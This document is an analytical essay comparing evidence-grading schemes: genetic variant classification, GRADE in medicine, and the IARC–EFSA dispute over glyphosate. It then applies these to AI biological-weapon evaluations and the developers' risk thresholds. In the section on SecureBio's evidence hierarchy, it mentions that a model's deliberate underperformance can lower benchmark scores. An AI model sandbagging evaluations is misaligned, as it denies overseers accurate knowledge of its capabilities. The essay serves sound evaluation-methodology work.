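Biesecker's *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* reports a trial of the new standards on 30 variants. On a three-level scale, more than 90 per cent of the graders agreed on 28 of the variants. On a seven-level scale, agreement fell below 80 per cent for four variants, three of which were large deletions of a kind for which there was little draft guidance.

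These figures are far higher than the 34 per cent of 2016, but they measure something easier. The 2016 study counted agreement only when every laboratory chose the same one of five classes, while the pilot measured the share of graders who agreed. The pilot also gave the graders the evidence, so it couldn't test whether they would have found the same evidence themselves. Even when their scores were consistent, the graders didn't always accept the resulting class. When the organisers asked them about it, they unanimously agreed with the class for only 6 of the 30 variants.

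ClinGen labels its profile a draft that may change significantly, and it is still discussing how to record a score that a grader has edited by hand. In March 2026, ACMG's board approved a statement on variants of uncertain significance that still refers to the five classes in the existing guidelines.

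## Medical evidence: grading certainty apart from the size of an effect

Geneticists combine evidence to answer a yes-or-no question about a variant. Doctors who write treatment guidelines also need to estimate a quantity, such as how much a drug lowers the risk of death, and to know how much to trust that estimate. Most of them use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. A working group of doctors and researchers began developing it in 2000, according to *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013). Cochrane, which is known for its reviews of medical research, has adopted it.

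Raters using GRADE assess all the studies of one outcome together and rate the certainty of that evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence about the same drug can have high certainty for survival and low certainty for quality of life. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified version of GRADE, defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The threshold might be zero effect or the smallest benefit that patients would care about.

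*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, also explains the standard wording for each level. Reviewers write that a drug "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, that it "probably" does when certainty is moderate, and that it "may" when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they call the drug's effects "very uncertain".

The starting level depends on study design. Randomised trials start at high. Studies without random assignment start at low, because people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the result. Raters then lower or raise the level.

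### Large effects and weak evidence

Certainty can be high when an effect is small, or the reverse. Schünemann and colleagues describe randomised trials in which patients with advanced lung cancer had either radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy with chemotherapy. The evidence was high quality, but the chemotherapy added only a few months of life on average and caused harms. A guideline panel might therefore recommend it only weakly.

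*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which steroids were tested for pneumonia. Six trials with a high risk of bias suggested that steroids shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days. Three better trials, with more than three times as many patients, put the reduction at one day. The reviewers used the one-day figure, so the larger effect in the weaker trials didn't count in the drug's favour.

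GRADE also separates certainty from the strength of a recommendation, much as an AI developer can separate its evidence from its choice of safeguards. A panel may make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence if it thinks the stakes justify it, but the evidence keeps its low rating.

### Five reasons to lower the rating

Each of five reasons can cost one or two levels, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*.

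Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran a study, such as letting the people who measured the results know who had received the drug. Raters must decide how many flaws make a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three flaws, and they consider a threshold above two questionable. They also admit that nobody knows how often such flaws distort a result.

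The direction of a bias also matters. In trials that added the drug primaquine to malaria treatment, doctors knew who was taking it and would probably have blamed it for more symptoms than it caused. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers didn't lower the certainty rating. By the same reasoning, evaluators need to discount a result for poor prompting if the AI model loses to experts, but not if it beats them.

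Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. It matters for a decision when some studies find benefit and others find harm, but may not when they differ only on whether the benefit is small or large. If raters can explain the disagreement well, they can split the question and grade each part. For example, surgery on narrowed neck arteries helped patients with symptoms and severe narrowing, but not those with moderate narrowing and no symptoms, so the reviewers graded the two groups separately and didn't lower either rating for inconsistency.

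Whether an estimate is precise enough depends on the size of effect that matters. A review of steroids for pneumonia estimated 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 52 fewer. If the question is whether steroids save any lives, Guyatt and colleagues would not lower the rating for imprecision, because the whole interval shows fewer deaths. If only a reduction of at least 10 deaths per 1,000 would matter, they would lower it, because the interval includes smaller reductions. A developer that hasn't decided how much uplift would matter can't judge whether its trial was precise enough.

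Publication bias arises when studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished. Researchers looked at 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A rater should therefore suspect publication bias when the evidence comes from small studies mostly funded by industry, even if nobody has found an unpublished study.

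Indirectness is a mismatch between the question that matters and the question researchers studied. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) divide a question into four elements: the population, the intervention, the comparator (what the other group gets) and the outcome. A mismatch matters only if it is likely to change the effect, so evidence from men can often be used for women without lowering the certainty rating.

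Outcomes cause the most trouble. Researchers often measure a surrogate, something easier to observe that they hope will track what patients care about. The less likely a change in the surrogate is to bring a change in the real outcome, the more the certainty rating drops. For a treatment meant to prevent heart attacks in patients with kidney failure, blood calcium and phosphate are so indirectly related to the outcome that using them lowers the rating by two levels. Calcium deposits in the heart's arteries are more closely related and may lower it by one. Another of Guyatt and colleagues' examples resembles the problem with AI benchmarks. A drug for dementia may improve patients' test scores without helping them function in daily life.

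### Reasons to raise it

Raters can also raise the certainty rating of evidence from studies without random assignment. If the studies are otherwise sound, Guyatt and colleagues would consider raising the rating one level for a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels for one above 5 or below 0.2. Hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain effects that large. In studies of sudden infant death, the odds were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which is enough to raise the rating one level.

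This is the one place where the size of an effect counts toward certainty, and a large effect doesn't make up for a badly run study. A second reason to raise certainty is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment produces more of the effect. Such a gradient can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The handbook adds a third reason, for cases where any remaining bias would probably have hidden the effect.

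### Do raters agree?

GRADE replaces one overall impression with a series of smaller judgements. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) tested whether this makes ratings more consistent between raters. Ten students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group did two training exercises and then rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. The table gives the reliability coefficients for two raters, where 1 is perfect reliability, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

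| Method | Students | Working group members |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.42) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| GRADE | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.75) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.79) |

Without the scheme, the experts agreed no better than the students. With it, both groups more than doubled their coefficients.

The two groups' coefficients were 0.74 and 0.80 with three raters, and 0.79 and 0.84 with four. These numbers rise almost exactly as a standard formula predicts for the average of several people's ratings:

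reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. For coefficients of 0.66 and 0.72, the formula gives single-rater reliabilities of about 0.49 and 0.56. If the published coefficients describe averages, as the pattern suggests, an organisation that relies on a single trained grader should expect a reliability nearer 0.5 than 0.7.

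Mustafa and colleagues also paired the raters at random and asked each pair for a joint rating, but this didn't improve reliability. Discussion had helped the genetics laboratories a great deal, but in that case the laboratories that disagreed had talked to one another. Two raters who settle their differences have no particular reason to move closer to other pairs.

The result is encouraging, though some of GRADE's leading developers co-wrote the study, and many of the raters belonged to their working group. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had two reviewers independently grade evidence from three systematic reviews and found only poor to moderate agreement. In *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, Meader, King and colleagues (2014) thought GRADE's complexity made it hard to apply consistently, and wrote a checklist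 to help.

### A hierarchy for AI and biological risk

In AI, the closest thing to GRADE's starting levels is a four-tier ranking of evidence in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

| Tier | Evidence | Assessment in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theoretical arguments, including expert interviews and forecasts | Cheap, and enough to start the field, but unlikely to convince a sceptic |
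| 2 | Evals, meaning any test of a model's abilities on a computer | Cheap and repeatable, but with a poorly understood link to real harm |
| 3 | Uplift trials in real laboratories | The most convincing evidence short of an incident, if researchers do them well |
| 4 | Actual attacks or near-misses that AI made possible | Closest to conclusive, though it would be hard to prove that AI made the difference |

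Benchmarks are in the second tier, along with agent tasks and experts' attempts to draw out rare knowledge. Demonstrations, such as a single alarming transcript, have no tier. The author sees them as a way of presenting evidence that should come from elsewhere.

The author accepts several criticisms of benchmarks. Answers can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, while weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance can lower it. Once regulation depends on a score, a developer also has a reason to keep it low. A small improvement on a benchmark might also coincide with a sudden jump in practical usefulness, as happened with coding agents.

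The main reasons to use benchmarks anyway are cost and time. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build and much less to run on a new model, while a large enough uplift trial costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, but not for every new model. The author also values benchmarks for ruling capabilities out, but warns that wrongly ruling out a biological danger is far worse than a false alarm.

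The most interesting proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift". Vaccine researchers use easily measured immune responses to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Similarly, AI researchers could record where a model helped or misled people in a trial, then look for benchmark questions that reveal the same strengths and failures. A few expensive trials could then help researchers interpret the results of many cheap tests.

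An example from medicine suggests that this would help but not remove the problem. Schünemann and colleagues discuss breast cancer trials that measured the time before the disease got worse. That time was correlated with survival but didn't predict it reliably, so they would lower the certainty rating by one level.

### One benchmark result, two claims

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, published with the research centre CSET, Batalis (2026) treats AI evaluations as experiments and asks what each one measured and which claims that supports. Her first example, from her own field of biochemistry, is a laboratory test showing that treated cells contain less of a protein. The treatment may have stopped the cells making the protein, or it may have made them break it down faster, so a researcher could measure the drop accurately and still explain it wrongly.

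Her AI example is a test in which a model looks for errors added to published laboratory protocols. Success isn't direct evidence that the model can help a person work out why a real experiment failed. The skills may overlap, but a person with a failed experiment has no text containing a planted mistake for the model to find. They may have contaminated a sample, or left out the detail that matters when describing the problem.

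Suppose a developer reports that its model found the planted error in 160 of 200 protocols (80 per cent), while biologists found it in 60 per cent. GRADE has no starting level of certainty for a benchmark, since nobody received or went without a treatment. To see how far each reason for downgrading lowers the rating, suppose the result starts at high certainty and the developer ran the test carefully.

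| Reason for lowering | Claim: the model finds planted errors more often than biologists do | Claim: the model makes a novice more likely to succeed in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | None, if the questions were private and the markers didn't know whose answers they had | The same |
| Inconsistency | None, if similar tests agree | The same |
| Imprecision | None: the interval is about 74 to 85 per cent, well above 60 | None for the score itself |
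| Publication bias | None, if the developer listed its tests in advance and reported all of them | The same |
| Indirectness | None | Two levels |
| Certainty | High | Low |

Indirectness is the only reason to lower the certainty rating here, because the benchmark matches none of the four elements of the second claim. The population should be novices, but no novice took part. The intervention should be weeks of conversation with the model, and the comparator should be a novice with the internet, not an unaided biologist. The outcome should be an experiment that works, and a correct answer on paper is such a distant surrogate that it might justify lowering the rating by two levels on its own.

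Careless testing would add the other reasons to lower certainty. With only 20 protocols, a score of 80 per cent would have an interval of roughly 58 to 92 per cent, which includes the biologists' score. Publication bias might also work in the opposite direction from medicine. A drug company wants to show a large effect, whereas an AI developer may prefer not to publish a high score on a weapons test. The developer can fix both problems by writing more questions and publishing every result, but even with 10,000 more questions about planted errors, it would know very little about novices.

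Batalis doesn't regard any of this as a criticism of evaluations. A low rating for the second claim isn't a reason to discard the test, and Guyatt and colleagues think that even very low-certainty evidence is better than none. The rating mostly helps the developer decide what to test next, which in this case is whether novices can use the model's advice.

Laboratory evidence can be strong without any trial in people. If bacteria in a dish survive an antibiotic, doctors have good reason to choose another one, and Schünemann and colleagues accept that such findings can be high-quality evidence. Randomised trials showed that antibody treatments for covid-19 saved lives, but laboratory tests later showed that the treatments worked much less well against the omicron variant. A guideline panel strongly recommended against them without waiting for new trials.

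In both cases, the laboratory tests showed a failure at a step the treatment needed to work. A low benchmark score can help rule out a capability for the same reason.

### Good benchmarks and small trials

One objection to SecureBio's tiers is that they rank kinds of study, although quality varies widely within each kind. A test that requires a model to redesign a real pathogen's genome shares a tier with a multiple-choice quiz on college virology. Read literally, the tiers also rank a weekend uplift trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory above both tests.

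Suppose five of the ten friends have a model and three of them succeed, while one of the other five does. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but if the same four people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. SecureBio's author calls experiments on this scale "hardly better than anecdata" and accepts that the genome task is better evidence than the quiz, so nobody is defending the literal reading.

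GRADE deals with the objection by using a study's design only to set its starting level of certainty. The friends' trial would start at high, and could lose two levels for imprecision alone. A study can also end up higher than its design suggests. Researchers followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy, with no comparison group, and found about 1.6 cases of serious bleeding per 1,000. Such studies start at low and usually drop to very low. But people who haven't had a colonoscopy hardly ever bleed like this in any given month, so Guyatt and colleagues treat this study as high-certainty evidence.

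Even large trials can lose levels of certainty for indirectness. In a trial of an antidepressant to help smokers quit, more than 40 per cent of each group had stopped taking their pills within four weeks. After a year, 11 per cent of the drug group and 9 per cent of the placebo group had quit smoking. The trial shows what happens when doctors offer the drug, but it is poor evidence of what the drug does for people who take it. An uplift trial in which novices barely use the model has the same weakness, because a determined attacker would presumably use it a lot.

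The comparison group may also use AI unintentionally, since many ordinary tools now include it. Cancer researchers face a similar problem when patients in one group switch to the other group's drug. If the groups then do equally well, nobody can tell whether the drugs are equally good or the switching hid a difference. If one group still does better, the true difference is probably larger than the measured one. When some of the comparison group in an uplift trial may have used AI, a finding of an effect is therefore more trustworthy than a finding of no effect.

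Trials also go out of date. People who write guidelines on glucose monitors for diabetes must either exclude studies of obsolete devices or include them and be less certain of the conclusions. AI models change faster than glucose monitors, so the 153-person laboratory trial is already indirect evidence about today's models. A benchmark doesn't have this problem if a developer can rerun it on the day a new model is ready.

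GRADE doesn't distinguish well between pieces of weak evidence. If a grader started benchmarks at low, as GRADE does for studies without a comparison group, and then took off two levels for indirectness, the genome task and the college quiz would both end up at very low, the lowest level. The rating wouldn't help a developer choose between them, although one is clearly better evidence than the other. Most evidence about dangerous capabilities is indirect, so a version of GRADE for AI would need more levels at the bottom of the scale.

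## Cancer hazards: how two agencies read the glyphosate evidence differently

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges whether chemicals, viruses, jobs and habits can cause cancer. Like the geneticists, its experts use a lookup table to combine different kinds of evidence: studies of people, tumour counts in mice and rats, and laboratory tests for effects such as DNA damage.

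In March 2015 an IARC panel classed glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That October the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". The two agencies had much of the same evidence, and both explained their reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to see where it differed.

### Hazard and risk

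IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the current version of its rules, defines a cancer hazard as anything capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. IARC's groups describe only the strength of the evidence for a hazard. A chemical that gives cancer to one exposed worker in ten and another that gives it to one in a million would both belong in Group 1, the highest group, if good studies established that they cause cancer.

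IARC's "probably" has no numerical meaning and only signals stronger evidence than "possibly", whereas geneticists use "likely pathogenic" for a probability above 90 per cent. IARC identifies hazards even when the risk seems low, because millions of people may have small exposures that nobody has measured. It leaves regulation to governments. An AI developer that finds its model can plan a cyberattack has also identified a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has.

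### IARC's grades and groups

For each review, IARC chooses experts without conflicts of interest, who meet for about eight days. Subgroups grade the three kinds of evidence, and then the whole panel reviews the grades and chooses a class. The choice needs broad agreement but not unanimity.

The panel grades evidence from people as "sufficient" if it finds a link with cancer and can rule out chance, bias and confounding (other differences between exposed and unexposed people) with reasonable confidence. The evidence is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the panel can't rule out those other explanations. It is "inadequate" if the studies are too poor, imprecise or inconsistent for a conclusion, or if there are no studies.

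IARC usually classes animal evidence as sufficient if the agent it is assessing causes more malignant tumours in two species or in two independent studies of one species. One well-run study can be enough if they increase in both sexes. An increase in a suitable combination of benign and malignant tumours also counts.

Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent might cause cancer. The panel looks for ten characteristics that known carcinogens often have, such as damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation or suppressing the immune system. The evidence is strong if several kinds of experiment give consistent results, and it can count for more if it comes from exposed people or human cells.

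The panel then looks up the combination of grades.

| Group | People | Animals | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: carcinogenic | Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade |
| | Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in exposed people |
| 2A: probably carcinogenic | Limited | Sufficient | Strong only in cells or experimental systems, limited, or inadequate |
| | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or tissues |
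| | Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong in any system |
| | Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A |
| 2B: possibly carcinogenic | Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate |
| | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in experimental systems, limited, or inadequate |
| | Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong in any system |
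| | Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animals' tumours arise in a way that doesn't happen in people |
| 3: not classifiable | Inadequate | Sufficient | The same |
| | Any other combination | | |

Apart from the special cases, the table counts three findings: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence of a mechanism. One of these usually puts an agent in Group 2B, and two usually put it in Group 2A if at least one comes from people or human cells. Placement in Group 3 often reflects a lack of research and doesn't mean that an agent is safe. In exceptional cases, a panel may depart from the table if it gives clear reasons.

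The 2015 panel used an earlier version of IARC's method, in which panels already graded each kind of evidence and then combined the grades, according to the IARC toxicologist Guyton (2017). *IARC Monograph Evaluation of Glyphosate* (Guyton, Loomis and colleagues, 2018) shows a grid with human evidence on one side and animal evidence on the other. The panel rated the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer as limited in people and sufficient in animals. Guyton explained in Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* that those two grades would put glyphosate in Group 2A.

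Glyphosate would get the same classification under the 2019 table, unless a panel today decided that the evidence of DNA damage in exposed people was strong by itself. The panel would then put glyphosate in Group 1.

### Both agencies assessed the hazard

IARC and EFSA disagreed about the same question, whether glyphosate is a carcinogenic hazard. EFSA's *Conclusion on the peer review of the pesticide risk assessment* (2015) reports that all but one of the experts from EU countries who reviewed the evidence thought a carcinogenic hazard unlikely. EFSA also assesses risks, and in 2015 it set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight. The split is often explained by saying that IARC assesses hazards and EFSA assesses risks, but that can't explain a disagreement about the hazard itself. The explanation has to be in the evidence or in how the experts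 read it.

### Which studies counted

IARC's panels mostly review published studies. They consider an unpublished study only if enough of it is public for others to judge its quality and whether its results were selectively reported. Pesticide makers must test their products on animals but seldom publish the full reports. For glyphosate, the IARC panel therefore relied largely on summaries from other regulators, some more than a decade old, while EFSA had the full reports.

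EFSA used five mouse studies and nine rat studies, including three of each that IARC hadn't assessed. Germany, which wrote the first draft of the EU assessment, had missed some of the human studies that IARC used, but it reviewed them in an addendum before EFSA decided. The two agencies therefore had nearly the same human evidence.

IARC's policy can exclude well-run experiments, while EFSA's requires the public to trust an interpretation of data that few people can see. When an AI developer reports a low score on a weapons test but keeps the questions and answers private, outsiders likewise have to either disregard the result or trust it.

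The three mouse studies that IARC hadn't seen might not have changed its conclusion. The German assessment reported at least one statistically significant tumour trend in each. Two studies had trends for kidney tumours and two for malignant lymphoma. Members of IARC's panel later cited these trends as further support for their classification, while EFSA's experts thought the tumours were unrelated to glyphosate.

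### Glyphosate or Roundup

The EU review assessed pure glyphosate. IARC also assessed commercial products such as Roundup because people are mostly exposed to glyphosate mixed with other chemicals (IARC, 2016). Some surfactants in these products are far more toxic to cells than glyphosate. EFSA acknowledged that some published tests had found genetic damage from the products and wanted more work on their toxicity.

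This explains part of the disagreement about mechanisms, but the experts also disagreed about pure glyphosate, partly because some of the positive results came from mice injected with nearly lethal doses. Dying cells can have broken DNA whatever is killing them, so the EU reviewers gave these results little weight. IARC's panel also used studies of exposed people's blood cells and of animals other than mammals. It found strong evidence of oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells. Under IARC's rules, that is weak support by itself, because substances that don't cause cancer can also cause oxidative stress.

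IARC says its "sufficient" grade for the animal evidence came from studies of pure glyphosate, so the difference between the pure substance and the products containing it can't explain why the agencies disagreed about that evidence. AI evaluators also have to specify whether they are testing a bare model or the product people use, with its tools and filters.

### Reading the mouse studies

In one study of male mice, IARC's panel found that kidney tumours became more common as the dose rose. In another, it found the same trend for a blood-vessel cancer. No single dose group in either study differed significantly from the untreated mice. The panel also found more benign tumours in two rat studies.

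A made-up experiment shows how both statements about the mice can be true. Researchers give three groups of 50 mice a low, medium or high dose, and leave another 50 untreated. Kidney tumours appear in one medium-dose mouse, three high-dose mice and none of the others. A pairwise test compares only the high-dose and untreated groups. If three of those 100 mice were going to have tumours regardless of dose, all three would be in the high-dose group about 12 per cent of the time. A trend test uses all four groups, and the four tumours would fall this heavily at the higher doses by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Only the trend is significant by the usual 5 per cent standard.

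Trend tests are better than pairwise tests at finding effects on rare tumours. EFSA's experts accepted that the trends were significant but thought other considerations outweighed them. The pairwise tests showed no significant effect, the results weren't consistent between studies, the increases appeared only at very high doses, and the mice had no precancerous growths. Some results were also within the range seen in untreated animals from earlier experiments (historical controls).

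Under IARC's rules, a panel generally shouldn't dismiss a significant increase over a study's own controls just because it falls within the historical range. The top of that range is the highest rate in any earlier control group, so it can only rise as laboratories add more groups. Historical controls are still useful for rare tumours, because 50 untreated mice with no tumours don't show whether the normal rate is zero or 2 per cent. EFSA said it had used data from the laboratories that ran the experiments. Members of IARC's panel replied that the only historical data the German assessment cited matched the mouse strain in just one study, which was done more than ten years after those data were collected.

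The argument that the doses were too high is harder to dismiss. In one study that EFSA examined, lymphomas increased in mice that received 1,460 milligrams per kilogram a day, which would be about 88 grams a day for a 60-kilogram person. The recommended maximum for such studies is 1,000 milligrams per kilogram. Toxic doses can cause tumours as damaged tissue repairs itself, even if smaller doses would never cause them. The panel members answered that the mice in the studies showed no serious poisoning at the highest doses. Researchers also need high doses because their groups are small. If a dose caused cancer in one mouse in 1,000, a group of 50 would usually have no cases. EFSA eventually rejected the lymphoma study for another reason, a viral infection that could have affected the tumours.

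Each study also checks many tumour types, which makes false alarms more likely, as adding tests does under a single-trigger rule for AI models. But IARC's defenders count kidney tumour trends in three mouse studies. If each study had a 5 per cent chance of a false trend for a tumour named in advance, three or more false trends in five studies would happen only about once in 900 times. Nobody named kidney tumours in advance, so a chance result is more likely than that, but it is still unlikely enough that EFSA's experts needed their other reasons for discounting the trends too.

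### Weighing the studies of people

The human evidence mostly concerns non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. Several case-control studies, which compare people with and without the disease, found an association with glyphosate. Such studies often depend on memory, and patients looking for a cause may remember more pesticide use than healthy people do.

A cohort study avoids this by recording exposure first and then waiting to see who gets ill. The only one available for glyphosate in 2015, which followed US farm workers and others who used pesticides, found a relative risk of 1.1. Its confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 1.9, which is compatible with both no effect and nearly double the risk. A GRADE rater would probably mark it down for imprecision. It had 92 cases of lymphoma, compared with 650 in a pooled analysis of US case-control studies. The median follow-up was 6.7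 years, which may be too short for a cancer to develop.

IARC's panel rated this evidence as limited. Most of EFSA's experts called it "very limited" and inconclusive, though a minority would have rated it inadequate or limited. The German assessment found no "unequivocal evidence for a clear and strong association". That is a reason not to rate the evidence as sufficient, but IARC had rated it as limited, which only requires a causal link to be credible.

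Later work hasn't settled the matter. Balter's *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?* describes a very large study of agricultural workers that found no correlation. Other researchers reanalysed its data together with several more studies and reported "a compelling link".

### The grades mattered more than the table

EFSA didn't use IARC's grades, but an approximate translation shows what IARC's table would have done with its reading of the evidence.

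| Evidence | IARC's grade | EFSA's reading, roughly translated |
|---|---|---|
| People | Limited | Inadequate |
| Animals | Sufficient | Less than sufficient |
| Mechanism | Strong | Inadequate |
| Group in the 2019 table | 2A | 3 |

If IARC's panel had accepted EFSA's reading of the animal studies alone, it would still have put glyphosate in Group 2A, based on limited evidence in people and strong evidence for a mechanism. If it had also accepted EFSA's reading of the mechanistic evidence, it would have chosen Group 2B. It would have chosen Group 3 only if it had accepted EFSA's reading of the human studies as well.

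Applying the EU's rule to IARC's evidence grades would have given a similar result. The EU's definitions of limited and sufficient evidence are very close to IARC's, and its rule allows Category 1B, for presumed human carcinogens, when there is limited evidence in both people and animals. IARC's grades were at least that high. The EU system is also not generally more lenient. Of 53 pesticides that both systems had assessed by 2017, 29 had equivalent classes, and among the rest, the EU's class was stricter somewhat more often than IARC's.

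The agencies therefore disagreed mainly about what counts as evidence, and much less about how to combine human, animal and mechanistic findings. Their readings of the animal results, where IARC saw a significant trend and EFSA saw chance or poisoning, probably mattered more than their rules on unpublished studies, which got a lot of attention. But the agencies did disagree about how to combine results within the animal evidence. IARC's definition of "sufficient" sets a minimum number of positive studies but doesn't specify how many negative ones would cancel them, while EFSA's experts wanted consistency across all the studies.

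### The case against IARC, and the reply

The Glyphosate Task Force, a group of agrochemical companies, attacked IARC's methods as soon as the classification appeared. European regulators objected more specifically that IARC's panel couldn't check full study reports, counted tumours as evidence even at doses that may have been poisonous, and didn't explain why glyphosate would cause tumours in male mice but not in females. Other critics say that IARC's written procedures are too general to show how a panel gets from studies to a grade.

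People also disputed how IARC drafted its review. Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site, relays a Reuters report of ten changes between a draft and the published chapter on animal studies. Each change removed a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate causes tumors or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters couldn't find out who made the changes. IARC doesn't release drafts because it thinks they would mislead people about what the panel agreed after a week of discussion. Panels are supposed to revise drafts, so the changes don't prove misconduct, but without access to the drafts, outsiders can't easily find out why the conclusions changed.

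IARC's defenders, including several of the panel's members, replied by criticizing the German assessment for secrecy, because it named no authors, blacked out most of its references, and depended heavily on company studies that the public couldn't read. They also argued that the German reviewers had departed from the guidelines they cited, which recommend trend tests and comparison with a study's own controls. Three of the scientists who signed the reply were advising a US law firm in glyphosate lawsuits, and the companies that applied to renew glyphosate's EU approval supplied the unpublished studies. Both sides had interests at stake, but most of these arguments can be checked against the documents.

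### Where the agencies stand now

IARC still has glyphosate in Group 2A. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which classifies chemical hazards for the EU, decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence didn't justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

A large new animal study then led to another review. G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei* describes the experiment, which the Ramazzini Institute in Italy coordinated and published in June 2025. The researchers gave 1,020 rats pure glyphosate or one of two commercial products, from before birth until the age of two. The daily doses were 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram, and the lowest was the EU's acceptable daily intake. They reported more leukaemias and more tumours at several sites, including the liver, thyroid and nervous system.

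The study avoids some of the old objections because it is public, covers both glyphosate and its products, and uses doses far below the recommended maximum. Germany's risk assessment institute still found it hard to compare with earlier studies, saw no clear relationship between dose and effect for some tumours, and asked for the raw data and a closer look at the historical controls. In 2026 ECHA's experts decided the results didn't justify reclassification. Henderson also reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that ECHA stood by its 2022 decision. EFSA then had six months to say whether the study changes its risk assessment.

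In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for Bayer, which now makes Roundup. According to Maurin (2026, *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht*), the case was about who has authority over the matter, not whether glyphosate causes cancer.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found no cancer risk of concern in 2017 and is now revising that assessment. In August 2026 it asked the public whether its list of published studies was complete, according to National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026). In September it agreed to work with the US health department on questions that include whether glyphosate products and their surfactants cause cancer. The new assessment is expected by the end of the year, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026).

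Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses of glyphosate and cancer in November 2026, before peer review. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, presents them as a sharp contrast with the EPA's position. Health Nerd read the same analyses for *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) and found no new data and little support for a link.

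## Biological weapons: three developers, similar tests, different decisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, using many of the same kinds of test. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous. In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer by itself, High for biology. Google DeepMind has an extra step, in which a worrying result triggers an alert before anyone decides whether the model has reached a threshold.

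In the glyphosate dispute, two agencies answered the same question and disagreed mainly about the evidence. The three AI developers ask slightly different questions, so they can reach different answers even when their test results match.

### Three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them.

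CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as covid-19.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human help. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

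Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at the critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". This threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm.

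| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
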